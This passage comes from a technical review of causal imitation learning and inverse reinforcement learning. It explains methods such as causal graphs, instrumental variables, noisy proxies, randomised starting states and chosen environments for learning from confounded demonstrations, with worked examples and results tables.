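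Ruan, Zhang and colleagues prove in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* that, even with a correct graph, no policy is guaranteed to match the demonstrator if hidden variables can link the action to both the reward and the next state at every step. Suppose a demonstrator takes some action 70% of the time and then earns 0.9 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody knows what the action would have earned in the other 30% of cases, so always taking it could earn anything from 0.63 to 0.93 on average. When the hidden variables affect only the reward or only the next state, the paper gives algorithms that plan for the worst case within such limits, which is sometimes enough to match the demonstrator.

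### Graphs for long tasks

Checking the graph of a task with a thousand steps is impractical. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* instead applies the criterion to a short window of steps and reuses the answer throughout the task. This is valid if causal influences, including hidden ones, reach back only a limited number of steps and the causal structure is the same at every step.

In the experiments, a simulated four-legged "ant" and a humanoid had to walk through mazes. In the ant's mazes, a hidden wind pushed the robot and disturbed its compass. The compass reading predicted the demonstrator's turns in the recordings, but the researchers changed the wind for the test. According to the graph, the compass did not influence the demonstrator, so the causal methods did not use it. The humanoid's mazes had hidden tremors and a vibration sensor instead.

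The paper introduces two algorithms that use only the variables the graph allows. Causal SQIL gives each demonstrated step a reward of 1 and each of the learner's own steps a reward of 0, then runs reinforcement learning. Causal IQ-Learn estimates Q from the demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent, and its last column shows the best of four methods that ignored confounding.

| Maze | Demonstrator | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Causal cloning | Best non-causal method |
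|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 77.9 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 39.8 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

The gap in the ant's mazes is very large. In the large humanoid maze, the differences are too small to mean much, since 8.0 and 5.0 have standard errors of 2.7 and 2.2. When the wind was the same as in the recordings, the methods that used the compass did about as well as the others and sometimes better, so testing only under those conditions would not have revealed the problem.

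The researchers knew the graph because they had built the simulator, and in these tasks it served mainly to exclude one sensor. An engineer working with real recordings would have to justify excluding it some other way. The rewards of 1 and 0 in Causal SQIL are also used only for training and do not estimate what the demonstrator values.

### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable can remove the bias from a hidden confounder even if no recorded variable blocks the confounding. It must change the state, affect the action only through the state, and be unrelated to the confounder. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives an example from air travel. Ticket prices and sales both rise in the holidays, so higher prices seem to increase sales. Fuel costs change prices without changing demand, so they can be used to estimate the true effect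 of price on sales.

The same idea applies to a driver's response to the gap in front of her. For example, a signal on a motorway ramp might release cars at random, either far apart or close together. In this example, drivers accelerate by 1 unit for each extra unit of gap. Drivers in a hurry also follow 1 unit closer than average and accelerate by 2 units more, while the others follow 1 unit farther back and accelerate by 2 units less. The recordings don't show who is in a hurry. The four cases below are equally common, and the numbers are differences from the average.

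| Signal | Driver | Gap | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart | in a hurry | 0 | 2 |
| Far apart | not in a hurry | 2 | 0 |
| Close together | in a hurry | −2 | 0 |
| Close together | not in a hurry | 0 | −2 |

The average acceleration is 0 at every gap, so a cloned policy would ignore the gap and could run into the car ahead. Comparing the two signal settings recovers the true response to the gap. The average gap and average acceleration are both 1 when the signal spaces cars far apart, and both −1 when it releases them close together. Acceleration therefore rises by 2 when the gap rises by 2, or 1 per unit. Hurried drivers are equally common under both settings, so their influence cancels out.

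This identifies how the action depends on the state, but not why. By design, it also filters out a driver's hurry, which may be the best clue in the data to what the driver values that day.

Most recordings contain no signal that someone set up to serve as an instrument, so *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) looks for instruments among earlier states. If a distraction affects a driver's actions for several steps, recent states are invalid instruments because the distraction has already influenced them, but a state from before it began can be valid. Older states are usually less informative about the current one, so going back as far as possible is not a safe default.

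Zeng and colleagues test each earlier state as a candidate instrument. They fit a policy as if the candidate were valid, subtract its predictions from the recorded actions, and test whether the remainder is independent of the candidate. In linear models with unlimited data, only valid instruments pass, provided that some of the noise is non-Gaussian. If all the noise is Gaussian, every candidate passes, so the test can't distinguish valid instruments from invalid ones. They prove a similar result for non-linear models under a different technical condition.

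In three simulated control tasks, the test eventually found the right instrument more than 80% of the time for every type of confounder Zeng and colleagues tried. The resulting policies had lower errors and earned more reward than those from cloning and from two earlier methods that always use the previous state as the instrument. But they also did better when there was no confounding, so part of the advantage may come from something other than correcting for it. Zeng and colleagues warn that performance may fall if the pattern of confounding changes over time.

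### Noisy measurements as proxies

Bo and Ghassami's method needs two proxies, or imperfect indicators, of the hidden condition the demonstrator responds to. One is a noisy measurement and the other is the previous recorded state.

Suppose a driver can feel whether the road is slippery. At high speed, she brakes 90% of the time on slippery roads and 10% of the time on dry ones. The road is slippery 60% of the time overall, but only 20% of the time when she is going fast, because she usually slows down when it is slippery. A clone that sees only her speed learns that she brakes 26% of the time at high speed, so it doesn't brake. If someone set her speed to high regardless of the road, she would brake 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time.

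The learner has a sensor that is right 80% of the time, but it doesn't know this error rate. It also knows her previous speed. Suppose the road is slippery in 10% of the high-speed moments that follow a high speed and in 50% of those that follow a low speed. The recordings then show this:

| High-speed moments | Sensor reads "slippery" | She brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Previous speed high | 26% | 18% |
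| Previous speed low | 50% | 50% |

From the first row to the second, the sensor figure rises by 24 points and braking by 32, so each point on the sensor corresponds to 4/3 points of braking. Over all the recordings, the sensor reads "slippery" 56% of the time, 30 points above the first row. The estimate is therefore 18 + 30 × 4/3 = 58%, the correct answer.

The proxies thus identify how often the demonstrator would take each action if someone set the recorded state, averaged over the hidden condition. They do not identify her reward, or even her full policy, which distinguishes slippery roads from dry ones. The learned policy takes the most common action in this average, so it always brakes at high speed. Braking matches only 26% of her high-speed decisions in the recordings, while the clone matches 74%. The method is worthwhile only if the link between speed and road conditions, or the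 sensor itself, may change. A new sensor doesn't affect the final policy, which doesn't use one.

The calculation requires the sensor's errors to be unrelated to speed, given the road. Both proxies must also be informative enough to distinguish all the values of the hidden condition. Bo and Ghassami tested the method on real vital signs from intensive care, with blood lactate as the hidden condition. The method imitated the demonstrator more accurately than cloning when they changed the mix of patients or the measurement noise. However, the dataset did not include the doctors' treatments, so Bo and Ghassami simulated the decisions with their own rule.

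### Choosing the starting state

Someone who can intervene needs fewer such assumptions. The most direct intervention is to show the demonstrator situations in which two hypotheses predict different actions, as de Haan and colleagues did with their expert queries. The demonstrator must be available to answer, however, and in many tasks engineers can more easily control how each recording begins.

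In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use this to remove misleading features such as the brake light. They start each demonstration in a randomly chosen state. For every observed feature, they test whether any part of the starting state is statistically related both to that feature in the first frame and to the demonstrator's actions soon afterwards. If no part is related to both, they hide the feature from the imitator.

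The first frame matters because almost everything is correlated later on. By the middle of a trip, the driver's earlier actions have linked the brake light to the car's position and speed. At the start, randomisation makes the light unrelated to the state, so the method hides the light.

With unlimited demonstrations, the method never hides a true cause of the action, provided that the demonstrator follows the same policy throughout, reacts within a known number of steps, and uses only features that reflect the underlying state. With a randomised start, the method hides at least as many spurious features, and in some systems more. Unlike ICP, which may miss true causes, this method keeps them all but may also keep false ones. For instance, it would keep a pedestrian's shadow, because the shadow and the braking both depend on where the pedestrian is.

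Pfrommer and colleagues tested it on a cart that balances a pole and on a two-jointed arm, with the previous action displayed in a corner of the image. The imitator did much better than plain cloning on both tasks. On the cart, it did nearly as well as an imitator trained on images with that corner covered by hand. On the arm, it fell short of that standard, probably because the network that compressed the images had not fully separated the features.

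### Choosing the demonstrator's environment

The same strategy can identify a reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner choose the environments in which it observes a demonstrator. They distinguish two reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward. First, multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding the same constant to every reward never changes behaviour. Second, a particular environment may not give the demonstrator a reason to reveal a preference, a problem that new environments can fix.

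Their guarantee applies when the reward depends only on the state, the demonstrator acts optimally, and the learner can set any transition probabilities and see the whole resulting policy. The learner can then estimate every state's reward to within ε, on a scale where the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. The number of environments it needs grows only like log(d/ε), where d is the number of states. The one exception is a demonstrator who values all states equally, since any behaviour is then optimal.

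A lottery example shows why so few environments can be enough. Suppose rewards are scaled so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. The demonstrator chooses between staying in some state forever and a gamble with equal chances of staying forever in the best state or the worst. Her choice shows whether the state's reward is above or below 0.5. Each further choice, with adjusted odds, halves the remaining range, so ten choices locate the reward to within about 0.001. One environment can offer such a choice in every state at once.

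This degree of control can reveal preferences that passive observation never could, such as whether a driver likes rain. If an experimenter offers her two equally quick and safe routes, one wet and one dry, her choice shows which she prefers. Similarly, installing a lift would show whether the commuters prefer the stairs. The learner can also study one person at a time, so it doesn't have to assume that different people share a reward.

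Real experimenters cannot impose arbitrary dynamics. Amin and Singh show that when the environments must come from a fixed list, repeatedly picking the most informative one is within logarithmic factors of the best strategy. If experimenters cannot choose the environments at all, they can use Rolland and colleagues' rank condition to check whether the existing ones are enough.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a more practical version that picks the environment in which a policy based on the learner's current beliefs about the reward would lose the most. In their example, a maze contains three goals and some squares of lava, and the demonstrator always walks to the nearest goal. Repeated demonstrations in one maze would reveal only that goal. After demonstrations in three mazes chosen this way, the learner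 had found all three goals and most of the lava. They also prove that if the expected loss falls to zero in every available environment, the average of the rewards the learner still considers possible leads to optimal behaviour in all of them. This guarantees performance in those environments, but parts of the reward may remain unidentified.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, so even with chosen environments, a learner cannot infer a reward without assuming something about how people turn values into choices. A demonstrator who misunderstands an unfamiliar environment would also mislead the learner.

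Among the sources of information in the table, only chosen environments can identify the reward itself, and they require the most control.

| Source | What must be known beforehand | What it identifies | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance across demonstrators | Who gave each recording, and that everyone responds to the causes in the same way | Some or all causes of the action | People differ too little, or in what they value; a correlate is equally stable for everyone |
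| Causal graph | The arrows, including those from hidden variables and into the reward | A policy that matches the demonstrator's performance | An arrow is wrong or missing, or the graph rules out a guarantee |
| Instrumental variable | A variable that meets the three conditions, or enough about the noise to test for one | How the action responds to the state | The instrument affects the action by another route, or barely changes the state |
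| Two proxies | That both reflect the hidden condition and their errors are unrelated in the required way | The average action if someone set the state | The proxies are too uninformative, or the hidden condition becomes more or less common |
| Random starting states | Separate, meaningful features and a demonstrator with a stable policy | Features that are not causes of the action | Features are mixed together, or a spurious one reflects the state |
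| Questions to the demonstrator | A list of possible causes | The causes of the action | The list omits the true cause, or nobody is available to answer |
| Chosen environments | The dynamics of each environment, and how the demonstrator makes choices | The reward, up to units and a constant | The demonstrator makes mistakes, or no feasible environment offers the necessary choice |
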